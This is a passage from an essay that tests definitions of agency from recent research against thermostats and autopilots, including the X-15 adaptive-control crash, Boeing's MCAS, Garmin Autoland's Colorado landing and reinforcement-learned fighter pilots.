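Before the change, b is +2, and afterwards its true value is −2. If the controller moves b a third of the way towards the observed value each minute, b falls to 0.67 and then to −0.22, and the heater goes off after two minutes. The room stays cold because nothing in it can warm it any longer, but the definition requires only a change of policy, not success. On a hot day, the same controller would turn the altered heater on to cool the room.

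If an electrician repaired the heater in January, this controller would not detect the repair, because it no longer runs the heater in a cold room and so never observes the effect. It would have to test the heater, much as Wiener's driver makes small test movements on an icy road. Whether the controller counts as an agent therefore depends on which changes the experimenter tries. Ashby's homeostat seems to pass for at least one change, since it found new settings after he reversed a connection.

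Kenton and colleagues added that the thermostat's classification changes if one includes the process that created it. The designers would have designed a different thermostat if they had known that the heater would cool, so the thermostat and its designers together adapt and are an agent. An experiment could therefore check the old objection that machines only serve other people's purposes. A device serves the purpose of whoever would have acted differently if its effects had been different, and for an ordinary thermostat that is the designer. By the same reasoning, a hammer and its maker together are an agent, so we learn very little about a device from its being part of such a pair.

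A system can also learn its rule by trial and error. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes a thermostat that begins by switching the heater at random and receives a reward of 1 whenever the room is within two degrees of 70°F. It might eventually arrive at "on below 70°F, otherwise off", the rule built into an ordinary thermostat. As long as it keeps learning, it could adapt to an altered heater. Once someone turns the learning off, it is an ordinary thermostat and fails the test. Kenton and colleagues accept this consequence, and for most systems that learn from rewards, they count the training process as an agent but not the finished policy.

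### Scoring a goal by its predictions

Two of the authors of *Discovering Agents* later helped to develop a different test. MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, objected that a researcher can draw the causal diagram of the same mouse with or without separate variables for its decision rule and the facts it depends on. The 2022 procedure finds an agent in one diagram and none in the other. They also thought that being directed at a goal is a matter of degree. Their measure compares a prediction based on a goal with pure chance:

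score = average of log(probability predicted for the action taken) − log(1 / number of options)

The goal-based prediction gives each action a probability proportional to exp(β × expected value), where the expected value is how well the action is expected to serve the goal. The number β represents how reliably the system pursues the goal, and the measure uses the β that best predicts the system's actions. When β is zero, every action is equally likely, and as β increases, the probability concentrates on the best action.

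Suppose a mouse with two options goes towards the cheese 80% of the time. The best goal-based prediction scores −0.50 on average and chance scores log(1/2) = −0.69, so the mouse gets the difference, 0.19 nats (the unit for natural logarithms). A mouse that always goes towards the cheese gets 0 − (−0.69) = 0.69, or log 2, which is the maximum for a choice between two options.

A perfect on/off thermostat also chooses between two options and always picks the one that better keeps the room at its setpoint, so it scores 0.69 per choice, the maximum. MacDermott and colleagues do not discuss thermostats, but nothing in their formula excludes one. A heater that is stuck on scores zero for the same goal if the room is too warm as often as it is too cold, so the formula excludes it.

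The thermostat even keeps its maximum score after someone rewires the heater so that its choices are always wrong, because a system that always defeats a goal is as easy to predict from that goal as one that always serves it. MacDermott and colleagues note this property and think it suits a measure of how unlikely a result is to be an accident, but they suggest giving such systems a negative score if that seems preferable. With either scoring, the thermostat's choices are as predictable as before, and an experimenter can see that it cannot adapt only by changing the wiring.

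Scores from different problems are hard to compare because they add up over choices. A thermostat that decides once a minute could score nearly 1,000 nats in a day. A chess player with 35 legal moves, one of them best, could score at most log 35, or 3.6 nats, per move, which comes to 142 nats in a 40-move game. The thermostat's higher score does not mean that it is more of an agent. MacDermott and colleagues interpret the score as the amount of evidence that a system is pursuing a goal and not acting at random, and a day of correct switching is very strong evidence of that.

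Reaching an easy goal is weaker evidence that a system is pursuing it. In one experiment, a simulated agent crossed a windy grid to a target in the corner while avoiding a cliff. When MacDermott and colleagues widened the target from one square to three, the best policy's score fell from 37.8 to 16.8, because more policies would have done well. Similarly, a thermostat would score low for keeping a room between 5° and 35°C.

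The choice of goal matters even more. Any system that always responds to the same situation in the same way gets the maximum score for the goal of doing exactly what it does. The two goals that fit a thermostat's ordinary behaviour, a warm room and a certain sensor reading, also get the same score as each other. MacDermott and colleagues suggest that experiments like Kenton's could separate true goals from those that happen to fit. McCarthy's example of a child holding a candle under the thermostat is such an experiment. The furnace goes off while the room is still cold, which is what we would expect if the goal were a certain sensor reading, but not if it were a warm room.

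### Knowing what actions do

Miehling, Ramamurthy and colleagues (2025) adopted Kenton's definition in *Agentic AI Needs a Systems Theory* and spelled out what it requires. In their account, a system has functional agency if it generates actions that serve an objective, can represent how actions relate to outcomes, and adapts its behaviour when that relationship changes. They treat functional agency as a matter of degree but consider a thermostat to have none. It generates actions, but any model of how heating works is implicit in its design, and its thresholds are fixed. They contrast it with robotic grippers that adjust their grasp when a finger becomes less responsive.

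The controller that learns the sign of its effect meets all three conditions, and its model of outcomes is just the number b. Miehling and colleagues can accept this, because functional agency covers only the choice of means, not goals. But the example shows that the second condition is easy to meet unless someone specifies how good the model has to be.

Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, proved a theorem that does specify this, for agents that can achieve many different goals. A world model, in their sense, is an approximation of P, the probability that a particular action in a particular situation leads to a particular next situation. A goal can be a series of subgoals to reach in order, or a choice between several such series, and its depth n is the number of subgoals in the longest series. The agent need not be perfect. Its chance of achieving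 any goal up to depth n only has to be at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance. The theorem states that the agent's choices then determine every such probability, with an error no larger than

√(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)))

For example, if an event has a 50% chance, a perfect agent with a depth of 101 reveals that chance to within about 7 percentage points, and an agent that succeeds half as often reveals it to within 10.

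The proof offers the agent choices between incompatible goals. For example, suppose a faulty heater lights only on some presses of its button. A questioner tells an agent to press the button 100 times and lets it choose between two goals, that the heater lights at most 40 times or that it lights more often. A competent agent chooses the likelier goal. The questioner can raise the threshold of 40 until the agent's choice changes, and so learn roughly how often the heater lights. The agent's policy must contain this information for the agent to keep choosing well.

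This result is stronger than the good regulator theorem, in which even a list of responses counted as a model. It shows that someone could reconstruct a model from the agent's choices, but not that the agent has a separate component that it consults. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) notes that the term remains ambiguous and that even a policy can count as implicitly containing a model. Richens and colleagues assumed that the agent observes its surroundings completely and acts without randomness. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends the result beyond those conditions.

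The theorem does not cover a thermostat, which accepts only one kind of goal, a temperature. A second theorem by Richens and colleagues, about myopic agents, suggests why a thermostat can work without a world model. A myopic agent's goals depend only on what happens immediately after its next action. Even if such an agent always makes the best choice, its choices place no useful limit on any of the probabilities. If it turns the heater on in a cold room, "on" must be at least as likely as "off" to warm the room, but both chances could still be tiny or large. Richens and colleagues do not mention thermostats, but a device that acts only on the present temperature seems close to this case.

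The first theorem also shows only that a general agent must have a world model, not that anything with a world model is an agent. A weather simulation predicts far more than a thermostat can, but it pursues no goal.

Adlam, McQueen and Waegell (2025), in *Agency cannot be a purely quantum phenomenon*, require an agent to build a model of the world, use it to work out the likely consequences of different actions, and reliably perform the action with the highest expected utility. In their example, someone who thinks there is an 80% chance of rain is deciding whether to walk or take the bus. Walking is worth −5 in the rain and +5 in the dry, so its expected utility is 0.8 × (−5) + 0.2 × 5 = −3, and the bus is the better choice if its expected utility is above −3. A thermostat does not compare actions in this way. Adlam and colleagues accept that other fields may usefully call it an agent, but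 they exclude it because they are interested in the kind of deliberation that people engage in.

Adlam and colleagues argue that a table of situations and best actions can't replace deliberation in a complicated world because it would have to be impossibly large, as Russell and Norvig's table for chess was. A thermostat can rely on such a table because it needs only two entries.

### Rules that change

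The tests so far mostly infer agency from what a system does or would do. Kagan, Earp and colleagues (2025), in *A Quantifiable Information-Processing Hierarchy Provides a Necessary Condition for Detecting Agency*, distrust this approach, because very different mechanisms can produce the same behaviour. They divide systems into three classes by how they turn an input I into an output R. Leaving out random noise, the classes are:

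- Class I: R(t) = α(t) × I(t). The system only scales its input, by a factor that may vary over time but never depends on the input.
- Class II: R(t) = T[I(t)]. A fixed rule T transforms the input and can draw on a memory of earlier inputs.
- Class III: R(t) = Tₜ[I(t)], and Tₜ₊₁ = G(Tₜ, R(t)). The rule itself changes after each output.

Kagan and colleagues hold that agency requires Class III, though they do not claim that Class III is enough. They list "classical on/off thermostats" as an example of Class I and "Bang Bang" thermostats as an example of Class II, but "bang-bang" is engineers' name for on/off control. Such a thermostat is not an agent in either class, but its appearance in both suggests that the classes are harder to apply than the formulas imply.

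A thermostat seems to belong in Class II. Anyone who knows how a Class I system works should be able to calculate its input from its output, but "heater on" doesn't show whether the room is at 17° or 7°. McCarthy's thermostat also needs a simple memory, because in the middle of its range it leaves the heater as it was.

Kagan and colleagues simulated a system from each class, but unlike a real thermostat, theirs does not switch in response to its input. It switches between two fixed levels in time with a sine wave that is independent of the input, so it is closer to a heater on a timer.

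Their Class III example is a memristor, an electrical component whose resistance depends on its past inputs, with additions that adjust its sensitivity to recent activity. Its rule changes, but it has no goal outside itself, so being in Class III cannot be enough for agency. The controller that learns the sign of its effect also has a changing rule, though it fits the formula imperfectly. In the formula, the rule changes in response to the system's own output, R, whereas the controller changes its rule in response to what its output did to the room. Kenton's definition requires the controller's kind of change.

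Ferreira's September 2026 proposal, *When Intelligence Becomes Agency*, requires still more revision. Ferreira argues that a system lacking any one of five elements is not an agent, however capable it is. Perception identifies the system's situation, and intent holds its commitments. Affective-conative inference, as Ferreira calls it, weighs what matters at the moment and why. Constraint determines what the system may do, and feedback revises all the other elements based on what happens.

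A thermostat does not meet this definition. It has a sensor, a setpoint and perhaps a safety limit, but its feedback corrects only the temperature and never revises the setpoint, the limit or the rule. It also has only one target, which is always active, so it never has to choose among several. Ferreira argues that feedback alone does not explain how a system selects among possible targets or decides to do nothing. Ferreira's example is a personal assistant that receives a critical warning from its user's work, a burst of messages about a school event, and an alert that the user has not moved for hours. The assistant has to judge which matters most and whether to interrupt.

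The controller that learns the sign of its effect would also fail, since it revises its estimate of the heater but not its aim. Ferreira reports no experiments, and the requirement that each element be present "at least in part" is open to interpretation. Someone could argue that a thermostat's correction of the temperature is a partial form of feedback, but it would be harder to argue that a thermostat weighs what matters, even in part.

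### Whether the tests measure one thing

The table compares an ordinary thermostat with the controller that learns the sign of its effect. An asterisk marks a verdict that follows from a test's definitions but that its authors do not state.

| Test | Ordinary thermostat | Controller that learns the sign |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Orseau and colleagues | Borderline | Same as the thermostat while the heater works normally* |
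| Kenton and colleagues | Not an agent, unless one includes its designers | An agent, for changes it can detect* |
| MacDermott and colleagues | Maximum score, 0.69 nats per choice* | Same as the thermostat while the heater works normally* |
| Miehling and colleagues | No functional agency | Some functional agency* |
| Richens and colleagues | First theorem does not apply* | First theorem does not apply* |
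| Kagan and colleagues | Class I or II, so no agency | Probably Class III, so agency is possible* |
| Ferreira | Not an agent* | Not an agent* |

The disagreements matter because a system can do well on one test and badly on another, in either direction. The tests are therefore not just stricter or looser measurements of the same quantity. An ordinary thermostat gets the highest possible score on MacDermott's test, which measures goal pursuit, but fails Kenton's because it cannot adapt. A clumsy controller that learned its heater had been rewired and changed its policy accordingly would pass Kenton's test, but if it still made the right choice only 60% of the time, it would score just 0.02 nats per choice on MacDermott's.

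A system can also have an accurate world model without being able to adapt. A policy that never changes can satisfy the conditions of the first theorem by Richens and colleagues, and it then contains an accurate model of its world. If the world started to respond differently to its actions, the policy would go on as before, so Kenton and colleagues would not count it as an agent. The two results do not contradict each other, because the theorem assumes that the world's laws stay the same, while the criterion used by Kenton and colleagues concerns whether a system responds when the effects of its actions change.

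Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025), in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, think that disagreement of this kind is unavoidable. They start from four conditions, adapted mainly from Barandiaran and colleagues' definition of 2009, and argue that someone has to make a choice before applying any of them:

- An agent has a boundary, but one could draw it around the thermostat alone or include the heater.
- An agent is the source of its actions, but whether a causal diagram shows this depends on the variables in it.
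- An agent has a goal, but every system fits some goal. Even a broken thermostat that always sets the room to 20° could have the goal of setting it to 20°.
- An agent adapts, but turning the heater on when the room gets cold is either a change in behaviour or the same fixed rule at work.

Abel and colleagues call a set of such choices a reference frame and conclude that a system is an agent only relative to one. They offer a philosophical argument and leave a formal proof to later work. The other tests support this conclusion to some extent. The 2018 calculation depends on the list of possible goals, MacDermott's score depends on which variables one measures, and Kenton and colleagues say that what counts as a decision depends on the choice of variables.

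Kagan and colleagues reject the idea because it would make agency a property of the observer's perspective and not of the system. Yet the same objection applies to their own classes. If we count the current rule of a Class III system as part of its memory, then everything the system does follows a single fixed rule, which is to apply the rule in memory and then update it with G. The system is then Class II. Ashby had noticed much the same about the homeostat and its switches.

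Abel and colleagues go too far, however, when they call the choice of frame arbitrary. They leave open how to choose one, and suggest that the most useful frame might be the one that best predicts or explains behaviour. Often the reason for asking the question determines the frame. If an engineer needs to know whether a controller will cope with a wiring fault, the boundary is the controller's case and the relevant change is the reversal of the heater. In that frame, the ordinary thermostat fails the test no matter who runs it.

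## Autopilots measured against the definitions

The term "autopilot" now covers several layered controllers, and a classification that fits one may not fit the others. *Bringing AI to Autonomous Systems* (Sifakis, 2026) groups autopilots with industrial robots as traditional automation. That is right for most of these controllers, but some of the newer ones choose a speed, an airport or a manoeuvre that no pilot has specified.

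### The layers of an airliner's autopilot

The lowest layer stabilises the aircraft, much as Lawrence Sperry's device did in 1914. It damps motions in roll, pitch and yaw and holds a given attitude.

The next layer holds a heading or an altitude, typically with some version of the three-term law. Its output becomes the setpoint of the stabilising layer below. For example, if the aircraft is 10° off its heading, the heading controller might output a bank angle of 10°.

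Above that is a flight management computer, which follows a route. The pilots load a list of waypoints, and the computer works out how far the aircraft has strayed from the line between two of them. If the aircraft is half a mile left of the line, the result might be a heading 10° to the right, then a 10° bank, then a movement of the ailerons. Each of these setpoints comes from a formula one layer up, and only the waypoints come from a person. According to NASA's *Experience with the X-15 Adaptive Flight Control System* (1971), the X-15 rocket plane of the 1960s also had this arrangement, with "hold" modes that the pilot could select to add outer loops.

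The flight management computer also does something closer to choosing, because it compares speeds. Suppose an airliner burns 2,300 kg of fuel an hour at 440 knots and 2,500 kg at 460 knots. Over 1,000 nautical miles in still air, the faster speed saves about six minutes but burns about 208 kg more fuel, so it is worth flying only if the airline values an hour at more than 2,100 kg of fuel. In a 100-knot headwind, flying 20 knots faster saves nearly ten minutes over the same distance, and the break-even value falls to 1,100 kg. If the airline sets the value of an hour at 1,500 kg, the computer will pick the slower speed in still air and the faster one in the headwind. This makes it a utility-based agent in Russell and Norvig's classification, though the airline supplies the trade-off between time and fuel, which pilots call the cost index.

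Automatic landing adds no comparison of this kind. Radio beams from the runway define a path, and the autopilot treats any distance from the path as an error. Near the ground it switches to a law for the flare, in which the nose comes up and the descent slows. A simple version is

sink rate in feet per second = 2 + height in feet / 5

At 50 feet the aircraft is sinking at 12 feet per second, about normal for an approach, and it touches down nine seconds later at 2 feet per second. The controller uses only the height and a formula to perform this manoeuvre, which is delicate for a person.

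Mode logic connects the layers. When a pilot sets 10,000 feet and selects a climb, this also arms a second mode, which levels the aircraft off as it nears that altitude. On an approach, the armed landing mode replaces the heading mode once the receiver picks up the radio beam. Engineers wrote the modes and the conditions for switching between them, and the crew selects from those modes. A thermostat also has mode logic. Sifakis (2018), in *Autonomous Systems*, describes it as an automaton with two modes, on and off, and calls it automated but not autonomous because an explicit controller makes its decisions for a fixed set of goals.

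By Sifakis's 2018 definition, an autonomous agent needs at least one of five functions: interpreting what it senses, keeping a model of its environment up to date, choosing among goals, planning, and adapting itself. Heading hold has none of them. The flight management computer compares speeds, which is a modest kind of planning, so it seems to qualify. That is hard to reconcile with his later grouping of autopilots with traditional automation. His 2026 article also offers a measure of autonomy, which increases with the set of goals a system can pursue. A car that can overtake and cross junctions has far more autonomy than one that only keeps its lane.

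### The X-15's self-adjusting gains

An X-15 dropped from a B-52 bomber at about 45,000 feet and could climb past 350,000. The air thinned to almost nothing as it climbed, so a degree of tail movement that had moved the aircraft sharply at low altitude did very little. No single gain suits both conditions. Engineers can measure the air pressure and look up a suitable gain in a table, but the third X-15 carried a system that determined the gain itself. Its designers called the system self-adaptive, meaning that it changed its own parameters through "an internal process of measurement, evaluation, and adjustment".

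When the pilot moved the stick, a small circuit calculated how fast the aircraft should be pitching or rolling a moment later. The controller multiplied the difference between this rate and the measured one by the gain, and moved the tail accordingly. A higher gain made the aircraft follow the calculated response more closely, up to the point where the loop began to oscillate. A device called the gain changer raised the gain until a slight oscillation appeared, then adjusted it to keep the oscillation small. If thin air made the tail a tenth as effective, the loop could use roughly ten times the gain before it oscillated, and the gain changer would raise it without measuring speed or air density.

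The adaptive system worked well on most of its 65 flights. NASA judged the aircraft superior to the two X-15s with conventional systems for flights out of the atmosphere. In a simulator, the system gave acceptable handling even after engineers had altered the aerodynamics so much that nobody could have flown the aircraft without it. Pilots complained that it compensated too well, because it removed the change in trim that lowering the landing gear normally causes, which they relied on as a sign that the gear had moved.

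The weakness was the signal that the gain changer responded to, which was the size of an oscillation within a band of frequencies. Turbulence and electrical noise resembled such an oscillation, so they drove the gain down when it should have stayed high. A large, slow command could saturate the electronics and mask a real oscillation, and the gain then rose when it should have fallen. NASA wrote that the gain changer was "misled" in such incidents.

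Both kinds of trouble appeared on 15 November 1967, when Major Michael Adams flew the aircraft for a set of experiments. According to Barshi, Statler and Orr's *The Human Factors of an Early Space Accident*, the motor of an experimental probe in a wingtip pod began to arc one minute after launch, at about 90,000 feet, and the disturbance ran through the aircraft's electrical system for almost three minutes. Adams reported that he had lost his pitch and roll dampers. The small rockets that control the aircraft in near-vacuum worked only intermittently, as one would expect, because the system engaged them when its gain was high, and noise lowers the gain.

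Meanwhile the aircraft had begun to drift to the right. Adams switched to manual control of the rockets but apparently forgot to disengage the adaptive system. He had also switched his main attitude instrument out of its usual mode earlier, but seems to have read it as though he hadn't. Two and a half minutes after reporting the malfunction lights, he said he was in a spin. *The X-15 3-65 Accident* puts the loss of control at 230,000 feet and near Mach 5.

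The aircraft came out of the spin after three turns and entered an inverted dive. Seven seconds later the adaptive system began to oscillate, driving the control surfaces back and forth at their maximum rate of 26° per second. The gain should have dropped fast as the air thickened, but the saturated signals kept the system from detecting the need to lower it. Seventeen seconds after the oscillation began, the aircraft started to break up, and Adams was killed.

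Barshi and colleagues attribute the break-up to the loads from the oscillating surfaces. According to NASA's 1971 report, the saturated controls could no longer damp the motions left over from the spin, which continued until the forces exceeded the structure's limits. Both accounts describe the kind of fault that Wiener had compared with purpose tremor. There were other failures too. Nobody had required environmental testing of the probe before it flew, and Barshi and colleagues think the aircraft would very likely have been recoverable if the ground controllers had aborted when they saw clear signs of malfunction. *A Comprehensive Analysis of the X-15 Flight 3-65 Accident* (Dennehy, Orr and colleagues, 2014) calls it the only aerospace accident to kill the crew of a vehicle with an adaptive flight control system.

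In a precise sense, the system did not understand what was happening. It adjusted one number in response to one measurement, and it could not represent the possibility that the measurement no longer indicated what it usually did. A pilot who felt the stick shaking and knew about the wiring fault could have connected the two.

The same narrowness limited which changes the system could adapt to. It handled a weaker or stronger tail very well. But if someone had connected the tail backwards, each correction would have enlarged the error, probably without causing oscillation. Without oscillation, nothing would have lowered the gain, so the gain changer would have raised it and made the error worse. Ashby's homeostat was clumsy, but it would have switched to another setting.

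Engineers kept working on adaptive control after the X-15 accident. In *Adaptive Control and the NASA X–15 Program*, Dydek, Annaswamy and Lavretsky reproduced the accident in a detailed simulation and used later theory to design a provably correct replacement for the controller. NASA's *50 Years Later, the X-15 Is Still a Platform for Knowledge* reports that the adaptive control for the agency's Space Launch System rocket borrows concepts from the X-15.

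Replacing the gain changer with a neural network has not removed the difficulty. *Neural Network-based Control Systems with Application to Flight Control* (2026) describes NASA test flights from 2006 to 2008 in which such a network adjusted the controls after simulated damage. With faults in the control surfaces, pitch response improved slightly in some cases, but the pilot and the controls occasionally interacted to produce rolling oscillations. NASA's next project, in 2009, looked for adaptive methods that were easier to understand and verify.

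### MCAS and a single sensor

Unlike the X-15's controller, which changed itself in response to misleading evidence, the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS) on Boeing's 737 MAX never changed itself. It operated only when the autopilot was off, so it wasn't part of the autopilot. Boeing added it to make the MAX handle like earlier 737s, because the MAX's larger engines, mounted further forward, made the nose tend to rise at high angles of attack (the angle at which the air meets the wing).

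MCAS turned the horizontal stabiliser to push the nose down when the flaps were up, a pilot was flying by hand, and the angle-of-attack reading was above a threshold. It could turn the stabiliser by up to 2.5° in a little over nine seconds. If the pilot used the trim switches on the control column, MCAS stopped, but it acted again five seconds after the pilot released them if the reading was still high. The aircraft had two angle-of-attack sensors, but MCAS used only one on each flight.

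In October 2018, the sensor that MCAS was using on Lion Air Flight 610 read about 21° too high. MCAS pushed the nose down and the captain trimmed it back up more than twenty times before the crew lost control and the aircraft crashed into the Java Sea. A different sensor failure set off the same sequence on Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302 in March 2019. The two crashes killed 346 people.

The software did what its designers had specified. A sensor that reads 21° too high has the same effect on a feedback loop as a threshold 21° too low. If the threshold was 12°, the reading would drop below it only when the true angle fell below −9°, where the wing would be pushing the aircraft down. As with McCarthy's candle and the thermostat, the false reading helps distinguish two possible goals. The software's behavior on these flights fits the goal of keeping the reading low, but not the goal of keeping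 the angle of attack safe.

The day before the Lion Air crash, the same aircraft flew with the same fault. That crew switched off the electric motor that drives the stabiliser, trimmed by hand, and reached their destination. They could see that the aircraft was not about to stall, and they treated the repeated nose-down trim as a fault to isolate, a kind of step MCAS could not take.

Boeing did not have to make MCAS more like the crew to make it much safer. The redesign, which the US regulator approved in November 2020, compares the two sensors and disables MCAS when they disagree. It also limits MCAS to one push for each episode of high readings, and pilots can overcome that push with the control column. The redesigned system does not learn, plan or diagnose anything, so it is no more of an agent than the original. A controller can therefore be dangerous for reasons other than a lack of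 intelligence, such as the original's reliance on a single sensor reading.

### The emergency landing in Colorado

Garmin's Autoland takes over a higher level of control than any of these systems, because it replaces the pilots' plan with another. On 20 December 2025, a King Air B200, a twin-engine turboprop, took off from Aspen, Colorado, at 1:43 p.m. with two pilots and no passengers. Autoland landed it at Rocky Mountain Metropolitan Airport near Denver at 2:19 p.m. Heise's *Garmin Autoland lands King Air autonomously in emergency for the first time* takes both times from flight data. Garmin called it the first start-to-finish use of the system in an actual emergency.

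A pilot or passenger can start Autoland with a button. It can also start by itself if nobody has touched the controls for some time or if the cabin loses pressure. The operator, Buffalo River Aviation, says in a statement printed in AIN's *King Air B200 Lands Safely after Garmin Emergency Autoland Activation* that the cabin suddenly lost pressure as the aircraft climbed through 23,000 feet, the pilots put on their oxygen masks, and Autoland engaged by itself when the cabin altitude passed the safe limit. AVbrief's *Autoland Saves King Air, Everyone Safe, FAA, NTSB Launch Probes* reports that loss of pressure first triggers an emergency descent to 15,000 feet, and the landing sequence follows if the pilots do not intervene.

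The pilots did not intervene. The operator says they chose to leave Autoland on because they were in cloud and ice over mountains and did not know why the cabin had lost pressure. They watched the system and were ready to take over. King Air Magazine's *Garmin Autoland Achieves First Confirmed In-service Activation* explains that a pilot can deactivate Autoland at any time.

A synthetic voice on the radio gave the aircraft's registration, the words "pilot incapacitation", and the runway and time of landing. Some early news reports repeated the incapacitation as fact. The operator denies it, and an independent account supports the denial. A pilot who had just left the same airport told AIN that he heard somebody on the emergency frequency, apparently through an oxygen mask, report a loss of cabin pressure.

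Sweeney and Ali (2025), in *Small plane lands itself safely with Autoland system*, reported that the Federal Aviation Administration said it was investigating and that the National Transportation Safety Board said it was collecting information to decide whether to investigate. The FAA said in its statement that the system "was activated" but did not say how. Neither agency appears to have published a finding by early December 2026, so the claim that the system started automatically still rests on the operator's account. In October, Daleo (2026), in *More Than 2,500 Aircraft Now Equipped With Garmin Autoland*, still counted this as the only recorded activation in a real emergency.

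Choosing the airport was the most agent-like thing the system did. It considers weather, fuel, terrain and runway length, then navigates to the airport it has selected. Garmin's engineers chose those criteria, but the system, not a person, picked the airport for this emergency. That airport was already the flight's destination, so the comparison made less difference than it might have. Choosing also required the system to predict whether the aircraft could reach each runway and stop on it, which heading hold doesn't do.

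The radio message is much less impressive. According to the operator, it came from automated reporting functions that ran once the system was active, whatever the state of the crew. Nothing in the accounts of the flight indicates that the system had weighed evidence about the pilots' condition. Describing the message in McCarthy's terms, as a false belief that the pilots were incapacitated, is possible but suggests that it had. The simplest explanation is that the system sends the same message in every emergency. A person who had taken over the controls because the crew seemed unconscious would stop announcing this on hearing one of them speak. The system had no such step, and the operator noted that its functions were all-or-nothing, so the pilots could not keep the automated landing and correct the message.

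### Learned pilots

All the controllers described so far follow rules that engineers wrote. Newer ones are trained by reinforcement learning, in which a neural network flies a simulated aircraft and receives a reward for good results, and its weights are adjusted to increase that reward. Engineers would find it hard to write the rules for combat manoeuvres, but they can specify which outcomes count as winning.

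The US Air Force tests such networks on the X-62A VISTA, a heavily modified two-seat F-16. Lockheed Martin's *Flying Tactical AI From Classroom to Cockpit* (2026) describes how the company trained an agent to evade missiles. The training took hours and covered billions of simulated missions. Students at the Air Force Test Pilot School then tested the agent in flight at more than 100 test points. When its behaviour in flight needed correcting, engineers recreated it in simulation, changed the agent and loaded the new version onto the aircraft within hours.

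In the most recent published results, the X-62A intercepted a live T-38 jet 27 times over eight flights in April 2026. DefenseScoop's *Air Force expands autonomous flight tests with live, AI-enabled intercepts* (2026) reports that earlier tests had relied heavily on simulated sensor data, but in these flights the agent received the target's position from a real infrared sensor on the aircraft. Lockheed Martin's *Skunk Works Advances Sensor-Powered AI Fighter Intercept* (2026) calls this closing the "sensor-to-action loop", a phrase that Wiener and Bigelow would have recognised. The X-62A's problem is easier than theirs in one respect, because the aircraft can correct its course until it arrives, while the shells their predictor was meant to aim could not.

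The technology has also moved beyond a single experimental aircraft. In July 2026 the Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, announced that an AI agent was flying a standard F-16 fitted with a conversion kit, and that the pilot could switch between human and AI control (DARPA, 2026). The X-62A also carries test pilots so that they can disengage the agent if necessary (The Aviationist, 2026). On 26 October, Shield AI's Hivemind software flew several uncrewed Air Force aircraft in formation (Comoglio, 2026). Hand-written control laws can also hold a formation, so the flight does not show that the software learned to do it.

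How well a learned pilot flies is a separate question from whether it adapts. *BVR Sim* (2026), a paper on a simulator for long-range air combat, reports a direct test of adaptation. Researchers trained a network only on the F-16, froze it, and had it fly four other aircraft against a fixed opponent. The network issued high-level commands, and an ordinary inner-loop controller turned them into movements of the control surfaces. The network won 45.5% of its fights when the researchers set that controller's parameters for each new aircraft, and 13.2% when they kept the F-16 parameters.

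When the same commands produced different effects, the frozen network did much worse, and it improved because a person chose suitable settings one layer down. A network that could revise its own policy might have recovered some of the loss by itself. The exact figures are somewhat uncertain because they come from archived totals of one experiment, but the gap is large.

Small aircraft depend on people in the same way. *Autonomous fixed-wing interception using reinforcement learning* (2026) describes a learned controller on a real drone. The researchers had trouble keeping a moving target in the camera's view, so they switched to virtual targets, first stationary and then moving. The controller then flew much as it had in simulation, including swinging the rudder rapidly back and forth. Earlier flights had supplied data only 10 to 20 times a second, compared with 40 to 50 in training. A person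 had to find that mismatch because the controller's policy was fixed after training and could not detect it.

One response is to vary the simulated aircraft during training. *Learning Families of Fixed-Wing Aircraft Control Policies with Hypernetwork-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (2026) adds random errors to the aerodynamic coefficients, along with gusts, noisy sensors and delayed controls. A network trained this way should be able to control an aircraft that differs somewhat from its model, even though the network doesn't change in flight, much as a well-damped autopilot tolerates a range of loads.

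Sifakis gives one reason why such networks have stayed in test aircraft with a pilot at hand. Safety-critical systems need failure rates of around one in a hundred million hours, and he argues that engineers cannot currently show that AI components meet this standard. A hand-written control law is less capable, but engineers can prove some of its properties.

### The comparison

The table applies six of the criteria from earlier sections to five systems. "Learned pilot" means a network like the X-62A's.

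| System | Purpose in the 1943 sense | Changes its own parameters | Selects among plans | Would adapt if its actions had different effects | Can revise its goal | Has needs of its own |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Heading hold | Yes | No | No | No | No | No |
| Adaptive control (X-15) | Yes | Yes | No | To weaker or stronger effects, not to reversed ones | No | No |
| Route-following with automatic landing | Yes | No | Only speeds and descents on a given route | To wind, not to faulty controls | No | No |
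| Emergency landing system | Yes | No | Yes, among airports | To weather and runways, not to faulty controls | No | No |
| Learned pilot | Yes | In training only | Unclear | In training only | No | No |

Every system meets the purpose criterion because it uses feedback to reduce a measured error, whether that error is an angle, a distance from a radio beam or a distance from a target. MCAS would too. Because they all pass, the criterion cannot distinguish controllers from agents, though it does distinguish all of these systems from a heater on a timer, which uses no feedback.

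**Parameters.** Only the X-15's system changes its own gains in flight by measuring how well they work. Many autopilots use different gains at different speeds, but I have not counted them because they read the gains from a table that engineers filled in beforehand. A learned pilot's weights change constantly during training and stay fixed afterward, although in the missile-evasion project engineers also changed them between flights.

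**Plans.** Heading hold and the X-15's controller each calculate a single output without comparing alternatives. The route-following computer compares speeds and can calculate when to start a descent, but the pilots have already chosen the destination. Autoland compares destinations. It is unclear whether the learned pilot compares alternatives, because a network can produce a good manoeuvre either by weighing options internally or by going directly from situation to action, and the 27 successful intercepts could have come from either.

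**Different effects.** This is Kenton's test, and the entries depend on which effects one changes. Heading hold corrects for a steady wind, but the wind does not change the effect of each degree of bank. With reversed ailerons, heading hold fails as the ship's autopilot did with a reversed rudder. A headwind changes how much time a faster speed saves, and the route-following computer adjusts its chosen speed accordingly. Autoland would similarly pick another airport if a storm closed the first. Both resemble Kenton's mouse on the ice, but they adapt only to facts they receive as data. Garmin says Autoland does not work if the flight controls cannot move freely. The X-15's system, by contrast, adapted to the effect of the aircraft's tail but had no information about weather or runways.

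**Goals.** Mode logic changes an autopilot's target many times in a flight, but each new target comes from the crew's instructions or from a condition that engineers wrote, so the autopilot is not revising its own goal. Autoland changes the destination but keeps the aim of landing. In Colorado it announced a false reason for landing and still continued until the aircraft stopped, because only the pilots could cancel it. The learned pilot keeps the objective defined by its reward. The Air Force has also tested constraints on the X-62A meant to keep such agents within limits set by an operator.

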